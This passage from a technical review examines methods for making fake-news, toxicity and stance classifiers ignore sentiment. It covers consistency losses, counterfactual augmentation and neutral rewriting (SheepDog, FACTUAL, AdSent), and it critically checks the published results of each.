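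The penalty may not work as intended even with the right structure. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that, apart from the links in their graphs, the tone-free part of the text is statistically unrelated to sentiment. This assumption easily fails. In their example, book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, but they also mention plots and authors, and those words would remain if the sentiment changed. The tone-free part is then correlated with sentiment, so the penalty makes the classifier discard harmless information about the product.

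The same problem would arise in fake-news detection. If political articles are angrier than celebrity news, a detector that uses the topic will give different average scores to angry and calm articles, even if it ignores anger. Either penalty could then reduce the detector's use of the topic.

Of the two, the conditional penalty is probably the better choice for the standard news datasets. In LUN, the publisher determines the label and also shapes the text, which makes the data anti-causal. GossipCop is similar, because all its real articles come from one outlet. PolitiFact is less clear, since fact-checkers assign the label after reading the claims. But the marginal penalty would require a detector to label the same share of negative and neutral texts as fake, although 69% of the negative texts and 28% of the neutral ones in the full collection are fake. That would be right only if the claims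 were unrelated to the tone, and the same writer usually chooses both.

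## Training on pairs of texts that differ in sentiment

A penalty on groups of predictions can fall to zero while individual predictions still change with the tone. Many researchers therefore prefer to show the classifier two versions of a text, x and x′, that are meant to differ only in sentiment, and train it to give both the same answer. This method directly targets counterfactual invariance, f(x) = f(x′). The developer doesn't need to know whether the label came before or after the text, but someone has to write the second version, and the developer has to be sure that changing the tone doesn't change the correct label.

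### Augmentation and consistency

The simplest way to use a pair is augmentation, which adds the altered text to the training set with the original's label y:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y)

In the first section's example, the rule "emotional means fake" correctly classified 150 of 200 articles. If a developer adds a copy of every article in the opposite tone, the rule misclassifies 150 of the copies and correctly classifies 50. Its accuracy on all 400 texts is then 50%, so tone no longer helps to lower the cross-entropy loss L.

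A consistency loss uses the label only for the original and penalises the distance d between the two predictions:

L(f(x), y) + λ d(f(x), f(x′))

Here the cross-entropy term still rewards the classifier for using tone, because it covers only the original articles. The second term has to outweigh that reward, and whether it does depends on λ.

Suppose a detector gives a fake article a 0.9 probability of being fake and gives its neutral rewrite 0.4. Augmentation adds losses of 0.11 and 0.92 for the two versions, so training mostly raises the lower score. A consistency term pulls the two scores together, but it is zero whenever they match, whether at 0.9 or at 0.4. If the article is actually real, augmentation lowers both scores, while the consistency term on its own can copy the detector's mistake by raising the rewrite's score towards the original's. However, the consistency term needs no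 label, so a developer can also apply it to articles that nobody has fact-checked.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Developers can compare the probabilities themselves, the logits or the whole distributions. With two classes, the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the score before the classifier converts it into a probability. For distributions, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

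KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the pair scored 0.9 and 0.4, the probabilities differ by 0.5 and the logits, 2.20 and −0.41, differ by 2.60. The KL divergence depends on the order. It is 0.55 from 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.75 in the other direction, so some developers take the average, 0.65. Two more pairs show how the measures differ:

| Scores | Logits | Probabilities | KL, average of both directions |
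|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 13.81 | 0.998 | 6.89 |

The logit penalty is nearly as large for the second pair as for the first, although the detector rates both versions in that pair as almost certainly fake. Training to reduce the second pair's penalty is useful only if the developer plans to set a very high threshold for flagging an article.

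A penalty on probabilities has the opposite weakness. A small change in a logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, and that factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.4 but only 0.001 at 0.999. The penalty therefore has almost no gradient for the third pair, and training hardly corrects the verdicts even though they contradict each other completely. KL divergence barely penalizes the harmless difference in the second pair and still has a strong gradient for the third, which may be why the more recent methods below use it.

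### Counterfactual logit pairing

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used a consistency loss to train toxicity classifiers to ignore identity terms. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a logit difference of 7.8. From a comment x, they produced x′ by swapping one identity term for another, and they added λ|g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss, where g(x) is the classifier's logit for x. They call this counterfactual logit pairing. It extends a technique that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had used against adversarial inputs. To save computation, they drew one random swap per comment instead of trying every swap.

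They compared logit pairing with augmentation and with "blindness", which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. They trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments from a collection of 160,000. Of 47 single-word identity terms, they used 35 in training and held back 12 to check whether the invariance extended to unfamiliar terms. They conclude that blindness and logit pairing address the problem without harming the classifier's performance, but they do not claim this for augmentation.

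Blindness guarantees equal predictions when the two texts differ only in a listed term. The guarantee doesn't cover "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where other words change too. Texts that differ in sentiment are usually more like this pair, since the tone of an article depends on far more than a fixed list of words. Logit pairing can use an x′ produced in any way, including by rewriting a whole article.

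Garg and colleagues also had to handle pairs that should get different answers, such as "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not one. In one variant, they applied the penalty only to comments that raters had labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless when it mentions a different group, while a toxic one may be toxic only because of the group it mentions. This would not work for sentiment, since changing the sentiment can turn a harmless comment into an insult.

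### Datasets that teach the opposite

Researchers have published many datasets of altered texts, but most of them train a classifier to rely more on sentiment. The best-known example is Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They hired online workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 positive and negative film reviews with as few changes as possible, and gave each revised review the opposite label. Sentiment is the label to predict (Y) in this dataset, and the classifier should ignore whatever the workers left unchanged, such as the director's name.

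*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses a program to create such pairs. In the paper's book reviews, "free" was more common in negative reviews, as in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The program finds words that seem to determine the label, replaces them with antonyms and reverses the label, so this review gets a positive copy with "interesting" instead of "boring". If every review containing "free" gets such a copy, the word is equally common in both classes and no longer predicts the label. Adding the copies to the training data raised accuracy on human-edited reviews by 12 to 25 points. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to make freer and more natural edits, also to improve sentiment classifiers.

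A pair of texts that differ in sentiment can train a classifier either to use sentiment or to ignore it, depending on the labels. For example, if one version of a book review calls the book "boring" and the other calls it "interesting", labeling them "negative" and "positive" strengthens the classifier's use of sentiment, while labeling both "book review" weakens it. Before reusing such a dataset, a developer therefore has to check what the editors changed and whether the label changed with it.

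These datasets do offer evidence that adding revised texts helps more than adding ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues also collected revised examples for natural language inference. A model trained on 8,300 original and revised examples scored 67.1% on revised test examples. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 55.4%, and one trained on 500,000 ordinary examples scored 64.3%. On ordinary test examples, however, the model trained on the mixed set scored lowest, at 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for the same number of ordinary examples and 90.4% for 500,000.

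### Sentiment and stance

Stance detection needs pairs in which changing the tone changes the writer's position and pairs in which it does not. Some earlier attempts to remove shortcuts did not use altered texts. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, describe a BERT model that labelled a sarcastic tweet about Hillary Clinton "against" and gave the same label when they changed the target to atheism. To correct this, they train a branch of the network on the text without the target and subtract that branch's contribution at test time. This can reduce the influence of sentiment, but it also reduces the influence of everything else that the text suggests without the target.

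Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, address sentiment specifically, using a system called FACTUAL. They studied LLaMA-2-70b-chat, released in 2023, and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both are several generations old, so the size of their biases is weak evidence of how biased current models are. They used three datasets. Sem16 contains tweets about six topics and people, P-Stance contains tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and VAST covers a wide range of topics.

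#### Measuring the bias

Li and colleagues sort the texts by sentiment. Within each sentiment group, they calculate the model's recall for each stance and then the standard deviation of these recalls. For example, if a model recognises 80% of the positive texts that favour the target, 60% of those that are neutral towards it and 40% of those against it, the standard deviation is 16.3 percentage points. Their bias score is the average of the standard deviations for the positive, neutral and negative groups.

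This score is a poor measure of invariance because it doesn't compare the sentiment groups. A model that always answers "neutral" has recalls of 100%, 0% and 0% in every group and a bias score of 47.1, the highest possible, even though it ignores sentiment. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a sentiment bias. Compared with their overall recall, both models tended to overpredict support on positive texts and opposition on negative ones.

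They also report that F1 tends to be lower when bias scores are higher, with a correlation of −0.40 across 97 sets of results. Part of this correlation probably comes from how the scores are calculated, since both depend on recall.

#### Prompts that warn about sentiment

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the model's reliance on sentiment by changing the prompt. In one version, they added a warning that the sentiment of a sentence may not match the writer's attitude to the target. In another, they included four worked examples with reasoning. The table gives the bias scores for these prompts and, in the last two columns, for the trained system described below.

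| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | Warning | Worked examples | Network, no altered texts | FACTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, Sem16 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA-2, P-Stance | 23.4 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA-2, VAST | 16.9 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5, Sem16 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5, P-Stance | 23.7 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
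| GPT-3.5, VAST | 28.7 | 30.5 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 13.3 |

The warning raised the bias score in four of the six rows and lowered it noticeably in only one. Worked examples lowered GPT-3.5's score on all three datasets, by more than 12 points on VAST, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that prompting does not work is too strong for that model. With LLaMA-2, worked examples made the bias clearly worse on two datasets.

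#### How FACTUAL works

FACTUAL leaves the large model unchanged, so it also works with models available only through a paid service. The large model first outputs a stance and an explanation. A much smaller network, RoBERTa-base, then takes the text, the target, the stance and the explanation, and outputs a corrected stance. This calibration network, as Li and colleagues call it, is an ordinary classifier with the large model's output as extra input. They describe it as learning to undo the large model's bias, but nothing in its design limits it to that role.

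GPT-3.5 produced two altered versions of each training example. One expresses the same stance with different words and emotions and rewords the target. The other reverses the stance with minimal changes. Human evaluators checked 500 samples and found that 91% of the first kind and 89% of the second matched the instructions.

The loss adds up three terms, one for the original texts, one for the reworded texts and one for the reversed texts:

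L = L_original + L_same stance + L_reversed stance

The first two losses are ordinary cross-entropy with the original label, so they are a form of data augmentation rather than a consistency loss. Li and colleagues also call the third a cross-entropy loss, but their formula uses the original label with the opposite sign. Taken literally, the formula lowers the probability of the original stance on the reversed text without specifying which of the other two stances is correct.

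#### Results and ablations

FACTUAL had a lower bias score than the worked-examples prompt, which supplies its input, in all six rows. It also scored lower than the plain prompt in every row except LLaMA-2 on VAST, where it scored 19.9 and the plain prompt scored 16.9. A second table in the paper gives the plain prompt's score there as 23.9, which would make FACTUAL better, but the paper's breakdown by sentiment supports 16.9.

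On Sem16, most of the improvement came from the calibration network itself. With LLaMA-2, training the network on ordinary texts lowered the bias score from 27.5 to 15.4, and using the altered texts lowered the score further, to 9.6.

The altered texts mattered more for accuracy on targets absent from training. These are the macro F1 scores, with LLaMA-2 first and GPT-3.5 second. For Sem16 and P-Stance, the scores average only the classes "favour" and "against".

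| Test | Worked examples | Network, no altered texts | FACTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sem16, familiar targets | 68.0 / 73.3 | 71.6 / 70.4 | 73.8 / 76.2 |
| P-Stance, familiar targets | 80.8 / 80.9 | 84.3 / 83.9 | 85.0 / 84.2 |
| Sem16, unseen targets | 65.1 / 71.5 | 59.8 / 61.4 | 69.6 / 72.5 |
| P-Stance, unseen targets | 80.4 / 82.2 | 79.4 / 79.1 | 80.9 / 83.8 |
| VAST, unseen targets | 67.3 / 70.1 | 76.6 / 77.5 | 79.6 / 80.0 |

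On unseen Sem16 targets, a network trained only on ordinary texts lowered the large models' scores by 5 points with LLaMA-2 and 10 with GPT-3.5, presumably because it had learned corrections that fitted only its training topics. Training on the altered texts as well recovered this loss and a little more. With GPT-3.5, the final score was only one point above that of the prompt alone.

In tests on Sem16 and VAST, Li and colleagues also removed each kind of altered text in turn. Without the reworded texts, the bias score rose in all four comparisons, for example from 9.6 to 13.1 with LLaMA-2 on Sem16, while F1 fell by at most 2.5 points. Without the reversed texts, F1 fell by 2.2 to 4.5 points. The bias score hardly changed on Sem16 but rose on VAST, from 13.3 to 22.3 with GPT-3.5.

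In three of the four comparisons, using only the reversed texts gave a higher bias score than using no altered texts. With GPT-3.5 on VAST, the score was 26.5 instead of 17.3. A likely reason is that the easiest way to reverse a stance is to change the emotional words, so such pairs train the network to associate sentiment with stance, as Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews would.

The reworded texts are therefore the best evidence in the paper that altering sentiment helps, but they also change the vocabulary and the wording of the target, so the benefit may not come from sentiment alone. Li and colleagues did not count how often the predicted stance changed when only the sentiment did, which would have directly tested whether the classifier ignores sentiment.

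### SheepDog's consistency loss

Wu and colleagues combined rewriting with a consistency loss in SheepDog, a fake news detector. They first attacked 13 existing detectors by having a language model rewrite real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and fake ones in the style of CNN. Every detector's F1 score fell on every dataset, by 8.7 to 29.9 points on PolitiFact, 2.6 to 27.8 on GossipCop and 11.4 to 38.3 on LUN.

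One of the 13 was Zhang and colleagues' dual-emotion detector, which receives emotion features as extra input. It scored 87.8 on the original PolitiFact articles, compared with 85.0 for plain BERT. On the rewritten articles, it scored 72.4 and BERT scored 72.3. Its smaller advantages on GossipCop and LUN also shrank. The emotion features didn't make the detector worse than BERT on rewritten articles, but almost all of their benefit on PolitiFact disappeared when the writing style changed.

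To train SheepDog, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each training article twice. One version sounds reliable, with a tone chosen at random from "objective and professional" and "neutral". The other sounds unreliable, with a tone that is either "emotionally triggering" or "sensational". Both real and fake articles are rewritten in both ways, so the tone of a rewrite doesn't indicate whether it is labeled real or fake.

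Let p be SheepDog's prediction for the original, p_R for the reliable-sounding rewrite and p_U for the unreliable-sounding one. The style loss is the mean of two KL divergences:

L_style = ½ [KL between p_R and p + KL between p_U and p]

The original article also has a cross-entropy loss against its true label. The rewrites don't, so they affect the classifier only through their agreement with the original.

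SheepDog's second training signal is based on content. A large language model labels each fake training article with the reasons why it is fake, chosen from a fixed list that includes a lack of credible sources and false or misleading information. SheepDog learns to predict these reasons as well as whether an article is fake, which should steer the encoder towards features a fact-checker might use.

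With a BERT encoder, SheepDog scored 80.4 on LUN articles restyled as an attack, almost the same as plain BERT's 81.0 on the unaltered articles. But its accuracy fell sharply on PolitiFact articles rewritten to sound happy, which shows that training on reliable and sensational styles does not make a detector robust to every emotion.

### When the edits do not match the problem

A consistency loss is not always worth adding. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tested one on intent classification, which is recognising what a user wants a program to do. Requests with the same intent, such as "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?", needed to get the same answer so that an assistant could reuse a stored plan. Basu trained a small classifier on eight examples per class, made three variants of each example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalised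 differences between the predictions.

On a dataset with eight intents, accuracy fell from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, while training took more than three times as long. Basu regards these drops as noise, which seems right because accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between runs. On a harder dataset with 20 intents, accuracy stayed at about 21.6% and consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. This result is hard to interpret because the same classifier reaches 55.3% on this dataset elsewhere in the paper.

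According to Basu, the extra loss adds nothing because the classifier's ordinary training already pulls examples of the same class together. The edits may also have been the wrong kind. Deleting a word from "Check NVDA price" doesn't produce anything like "What's NVDA trading at?", so a classifier that gives the same answer after a deletion won't necessarily do so after a rephrasing. Deletion can also change the correct answer. "Check email" and "Send email" require different actions but become identical without the verb.

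In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) worked with an alteration that has neither problem: replacing the variable names in a question about cause and effect, such as "husband" and "alarm", with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃. The numbers and causal relations stay the same, so the correct answer cannot change, but language models often answer the renamed question differently.

Vernier combines augmentation and consistency. It adds the cross-entropy losses for both versions to the average of the two KL divergences between the model's answers to them. The KL term covers only the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". If it covered the whole vocabulary, it would also penalise harmless differences, such as the model being more likely to continue with "husband" after one version and "X₂" after the other.

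Yu trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the gap in accuracy between 200 original questions and their renamed versions:

| Training | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Original questions only | 9.5 |
| Original questions, with a consistency loss under random noise | 18.5 |
| Both versions, no consistency loss | 1.0 |
| Both versions, with the consistency loss | −2.5 |

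The third row shows the results for R-Drop, which runs each question through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off, and penalises any difference between the two answers. It raised accuracy to 96.5% on the original questions but only to 78.0% on the renamed ones. Like Basu's word edits, R-Drop trained the network to give the same answer despite changes that had little to do with the renaming in the test.

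In Vernier, nearly all of the improvement came from augmentation (training on both versions), and the consistency loss added little. Yu warns that the initial gap on these questions is small and uncertain, so a benchmark not used in training is the more important test. On 274 questions from such a benchmark, augmentation alone reduced the gap from 34.3 to 18.2 points, while the full method reduced it only to 23.4. With a larger model, the two methods did about equally well. Even though the symmetry was exact, training on one set of questions removed only part of the gap on another.

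Garg and colleagues had more success with logit pairing than with augmentation, but their models were small networks trained from scratch. If a large model learns to answer both versions of a text correctly, its predictions already agree, so a consistency loss has little to correct. For a sentiment-invariant classifier, it therefore makes sense to try labelled rewrites first and add a consistency loss if the predictions still differ, or if many of the available texts have no labels.

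Rewriting an article in another tone resembles the change that a fake-news detector must withstand much more closely than deleting random words does. But a language model that calms an angry article may also soften a claim or leave one out, so the rewrite isn't an exact symmetry like renaming variables. Replacing "husband" with X₂ throughout a question is certain to leave the answer unchanged.

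## Rewriting every text in a neutral tone

A developer can have a language model rewrite every text in a neutral tone before it reaches the classifier, so that the classifier doesn't have to learn from pairs to ignore tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues built AdSent on this idea and described it in January 2026. Theirs is the most direct study of sentiment invariance in fake-news detection, because they deliberately altered the sentiment of whole articles and measured how the verdicts changed.

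### How AdSent works

A language model first rewrites each training article in a neutral tone, and the rewrite keeps the original's label. The developer then fine-tunes a second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, to classify the rewrites as real or fake. (LLaMA is a family of models from Meta, and this one has eight billion parameters.) When a new article arrives, the first model neutralises it too, and the second classifies the result. With r for the rewriter and f for the classifier, the prediction is:

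f(r(X))

Fine-tuning proceeds as usual, with no second classifier to recover the tone and no penalty comparing predictions, so there is no λ to choose. Any invariance the detector has comes from r. If the rewriter turns every version of an article into the same text, then r(X(z)) = r(X(z′)), and any f, even a badly trained one, gives both versions the same answer because it receives the same input. Garg and colleagues' placeholder for identity terms gave the same kind of guarantee.

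Tone can't be replaced with a placeholder, though. Suppose one report calls a bill "shameful" and another calls it "brave". A perfect rewriter would return "The bill failed" for both. A real one might return "The controversial bill failed" for the first, which leaves a trace of the original tone in the classifier's input. Any tone the rewriter leaves in can therefore affect the detector's output, unless the classifier happens to ignore it.

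Tahmasebi and colleagues tested the rewriter's consistency on PolitiFact. They made a positive, a negative and a neutral version of each test article, neutralised all three, and had LLaMA classify the results without fine-tuning. Its macro F1 on each set was within two points of its score on articles rewritten only once, in a neutral tone. This is encouraging, but the scores could be similar even if individual articles got different verdicts. A stricter test would count the articles whose three neutralised versions did not all get the same verdict.

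Neutralising the training set also means that tone no longer helps the classifier during training. In the first section's example, a classifier that followed the rule "emotional means fake" would label every rewritten article real and be right about only half of them.

Training only on neutral text does not teach the classifier to ignore tone, so rewriting at prediction time matters. In a classifier with a single weight on tone, where tone is 1 for an emotional article and 0 for a neutral one, the gradient on that weight is the error times the tone. The gradient is therefore zero for every neutral article, and fine-tuning leaves the weight unchanged. If LLaMA is already biased against emotional writing, that bias could survive fine-tuning and affect predictions whenever someone skips the rewriting step. A real network has no separate weight for tone, so fine-tuning may change the bias anyway,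 but the training does not target it. Augmentation avoids this problem by training the classifier on both tones with the same label.

The method is also slow, because the rewriter has to generate an entire article before the classifier can give its one-word answer. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran each experiment with altered articles only once, partly because generating the long texts took so long.

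### How much existing detectors depend on sentiment

The first attack rested on the hypothesis that real news sounds more positive than fake news. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore had a language model make the real test articles negative and the fake ones positive. They tested two fine-tuned detectors, RoBERTa and SheepDog, and two zero-shot models, which received only a prompt and no training on labelled news. These are the macro F1 scores before and after the attack:

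| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 → 59.82 | 74.05 → 57.96 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 → 78.44 | 77.08 → 70.64 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 72.66 → 67.74 | 54.38 → 50.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 58.40 → 53.25 | 46.82 → 41.35 |

The fine-tuned detectors' scores fell more than the zero-shot models' did, which fits the idea that the detectors learned the link between tone and label from their training articles. The zero-shot models' scores also had less room to fall. Qwen's score on the unaltered GossipCop articles was already below the 50 or so expected from random guessing. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe LLaMA as the best and most robust model in this experiment, but SheepDog scored 10.7 points higher on the altered PolitiFact articles and 20.2 points higher on the altered GossipCop ones.

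RoBERTa's score falls the most, by 21.5 points, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Wu and colleagues split PolitiFact into the same training and test articles and reported 87.40 for RoBERTa on the original articles, 6 points more than the 81.33 here. With only 90 test articles, that gap amounts to five or six classifications. On GossipCop, the two papers report the same score for RoBERTa, 74.05.

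Part of the fall may also be unrelated to sentiment, because a language model that changes an article's tone also changes its wording. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, measured the effect of rewording alone. They had three language models paraphrase real and fake COVID-19 news, then applied the same 17 detectors to the originals and the paraphrases. Every detector scored lower on all three sets of paraphrases, by 0.8 to 6.8 points of F1. On LIAR, whose statements have six grades of truth, the results were mixed, and BERT's score rose from 23.2 to 25.1 on GPT's paraphrases. The comparison is rough because these are different texts from PolitiFact's. Rewording alone probably explains some of RoBERTa's loss, but not most of it.

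Paraphrasing is also an imperfect control, since it can change the sentiment by accident. Das and Dodge scored the sentiment of each COVID-19 text from −1 (fully negative) to 1 (fully positive), and about 7% of GPT's paraphrases differed from the original by more than 0.5. In one example, BERT detected a fake text that contained words like "hoax", but classified Llama's paraphrase, which mentioned verifying accuracy, as real. Das and Dodge suspect that such shifts cause some of the detectors' failures, but they call for a more comprehensive study. The abstract of *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, the conference version of their paper, also describes the shift only as "possible". The best control for AdSent's attack would be a rewrite of the same articles that keeps the original tone.

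### Which tone misleads LLaMA

Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote the entire test set in each of three tones to find out which sentiment makes fake news hardest to detect, and counted how often zero-shot LLaMA changed its verdict. PolitiFact has 45 real and 45 fake test articles, and GossipCop has 792 of each. The totals below are sums of their counts.

| Version of the articles | PolitiFact: real called fake | PolitiFact: fakes caught | GossipCop: real called fake | GossipCop: fakes caught |
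|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 22 | 159 | 267 |
| Positive | 12 | 25 | 401 | 438 |
| Negative | 13 | 30 | 431 | 505 |
| Neutral | 5 | 16 | 162 | 201 |

(The published counts for the positive PolitiFact articles add up to 89. The published F1 score fits if the missing article is a real one that LLaMA called real.)

LLaMA missed fake articles most often when they had been rewritten in a neutral tone. Of the 22 PolitiFact fakes it caught in their original form, it missed 10 after neutral rewriting, compared with 4 after positive and 2 after negative rewriting. Of the 267 it caught on GossipCop, it missed 128 after neutral rewriting, compared with 26 after positive and 34 after negative. This contradicted the initial hypothesis that a positive tone would make fakes pass as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues concluded that LLaMA tends to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones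 as fake, whether the emotion is positive or negative. They suggest this is because news agencies try to sound unbiased, while fake news uses emotion to persuade.

The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Neutral rewriting barely changed how often LLaMA answered "fake", from 22 to 21 of the 90 PolitiFact articles and from 27% to 23% of the GossipCop ones. LLaMA already tended to answer "real" on the original articles. Emotional rewriting had a much larger effect, raising the share of GossipCop articles that LLaMA called fake to 53% for the positive versions and 59% for the negative ones.

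These counts also show that macro F1 measures invariance poorly. On GossipCop, LLaMA's predictions differed between the original and negative versions of 632 of the 1,584 articles (40%), but its macro F1 was almost the same, at 54.38 on the originals and 54.29 on the negative versions. On the negative versions, it labeled many more real articles as fake but also caught many more fakes, and the two effects cancelled out in the score. The number of changed predictions directly measures counterfactual invariance.

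Fake articles rewritten in a neutral tone were the hardest to catch, so Tahmasebi and colleagues used neutral rewriting as the attack in the rest of their experiments. This makes sense if the main worry is authors disguising false stories, but it doesn't test whether a detector flags honest reporting because it sounds angry. LLaMA made this error on more than half of the real GossipCop articles when they were rewritten in a negative tone.

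### Results on neutralised articles

AdSent had the highest macro F1 on neutralised test articles in both datasets. The table also gives each detector's recall on real and on fake articles. DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, was fine-tuned on the original articles.

| Detector | PolitiFact F1 | Recall, real / fake | GossipCop F1 | Recall, real / fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 52.50 | 96% / 22% | 37.05 | 99% / 4% |
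| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 59.33 | 89% / 36% | 48.70 | 80% / 25% |
| DeBERTa | 67.03 | 77% / 40% | 70.35 | 55% / 87% |
| SheepDog | 82.98 | 69% / 98% | 39.63 | 7% / 96% |
| AdSent | 87.76 | 91% / 84% | 78.33 | 89% / 72% |

Some of these figures contain errors. The paper's text gives AdSent's GossipCop score as 78.56 instead of 78.33, and the two recalls imply an accuracy of 80.4%, not the 79.41% in the table. These differences are too small to affect the ranking. DeBERTa's PolitiFact results are less trustworthy because the paper lists a precision of 100% for both classes. That would mean every prediction was correct, which contradicts the recalls.

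In their abstract, Tahmasebi and colleagues say that fake-news detectors are generally biased towards treating neutral articles as real. The two zero-shot models have this bias, most obviously Qwen, which called nearly every neutral GossipCop article real. The fine-tuned detectors tend to call neutral articles fake. SheepDog did so for about 95% of the neutral GossipCop articles, including almost all the real ones. On PolitiFact, it flagged 14 of the 45 real articles and missed only one fake. DeBERTa flagged 45% of the real GossipCop articles and missed only 13% of the fakes.

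SheepDog's score of 39.63 on the neutral GossipCop articles is hard to explain. It is barely better than the 33.3 that a detector would get by giving every article the same answer, yet SheepDog's training included a reliable-sounding rewrite of every article, often written with the instruction to make it "neutral". The tendency of detectors to label text written by language models as fake, found in research that Das and Dodge cite, doesn't seem to account for the score. A language model also wrote the positive and negative articles, on which SheepDog scored 70.64, and SheepDog had trained on machine-written versions of real news. Tahmasebi and colleagues say that robustness to style does not fully carry over to sentiment, which may explain a moderate loss, such as the one on PolitiFact, but hardly a fall from 77.08 to 39.63 on the tone that SheepDog should know best. The run may also have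 been faulty, so someone should repeat the test before citing it as evidence against SheepDog's method.

### Neutral text or a larger model?

AdSent differs from SheepDog in its rewrites, its training loss and its underlying model all at once. LLaMA-3.1-8B has roughly 60 times as many parameters as SheepDog's RoBERTa encoder. To isolate the effect of neutralisation, the experiment needs the same LLaMA model fine-tuned in the same way on the original articles. None of the paper's tables includes this baseline. Here are the available macro F1 scores for LLaMA on PolitiFact:

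| Fine-tuning | Original test articles | Neutral test articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.66 | 59.33 |
| On original articles | no result | no result |
| On neutral rewrites (AdSent) | 89.90 | 87.76 |

Fine-tuning on neutral rewrites improved the score on neutral articles by 28 points, but fine-tuning on labelled news of any tone might have improved it by about as much. Neutralisation would account for almost none of AdSent's robustness if the middle row were 90 and 87, and for nearly all of it if the row were 92 and 65.

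Wu and colleagues ran such a comparison for SheepDog. They trained it without the rewrites but still had it predict the reasons an article is fake. On articles restyled to fool the classifier, the macro F1 fell from 80.99 to 76.71 on PolitiFact and from 85.63 to 53.27 on LUN, close to plain RoBERTa's 76.17 and 52.47. Removing the reasons and keeping the rewrites lowered the score by less than one point on each dataset. The rewrites clearly account for most of SheepDog's robustness.

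The nearest substitute for AdSent's missing baseline comes from an appendix to the same paper. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B once on the original articles alone and once with two restyled versions of each article added. They tested it on the restyled attack articles:

| LLaMA2-13B | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.24 | 25.79 | 32.64 |
| Fine-tuned on originals | 36.96 | 47.83 | 34.31 |
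| Fine-tuned on originals and rewrites | 44.44 | 56.06 | 42.22 |

With the same model, adding the rewrites raised the score by 7.5 to 8.2 points, which suggests that rewriting can help a large model beyond what fine-tuning gives it. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because Wu and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data in both cases, and adding two rewrites per article makes that pass three times as long. On PolitiFact, the model would have had about 68 updates with the rewrites and only 23 without them. Five of the six fine-tuned scores are also below 50, so the model had barely learned the task. AdSent used five passes, a newer model, and neutral rewrites instead of a mixture of styles, so these results can't fill in the empty row.

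Even AdSent's advantage over SheepDog is uncertain on PolitiFact. Its accuracy on the neutral articles was 4.4 points higher, or four articles out of 90. AdSent correctly classified ten more of the real articles and six fewer of the fakes, so the two detectors disagreed on at least 16 articles. If they were equally likely to be right on each disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time. The detectors differed more in the kind of error they made than in accuracy. AdSent wrongly flagged 4 real articles and missed 7 fakes, while SheepDog wrongly flagged 14 and missed 1. A fact-checking team that uses a detector to decide what to read might prefer SheepDog because it missed fewer fakes.

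Relying on single runs adds more noise. The first attack used negative rewrites of the real articles and positive rewrites of the fake ones, and the later counts cover negative and positive rewrites separately. Combining the matching counts gives zero-shot LLaMA a macro F1 of 63.1 on PolitiFact, compared with the 67.74 reported in the paper for the attack itself. The gap again amounts to four articles, probably because the language model produced different rewrites the second time.

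The GossipCop lead is harder to attribute to chance. AdSent correctly classified about 79% of the 1,584 neutral articles and DeBERTa about 71%, a difference of more than 130 articles. But DeBERTa is also a much smaller model trained on the original articles, so this comparison has the same problem as the one with SheepDog.

On the original PolitiFact articles, AdSent scored 89.90 and SheepDog scored 89.92. The meaning of AdSent's score depends on whether those articles were rewritten first. If they were, the "neutral" test articles were rewritten twice, and the two extra errors on them reflect the rewriter's inconsistency. If the originals went straight to the classifier, the score is more impressive, because a model fine-tuned only on neutral text would also have handled natural variations in tone.

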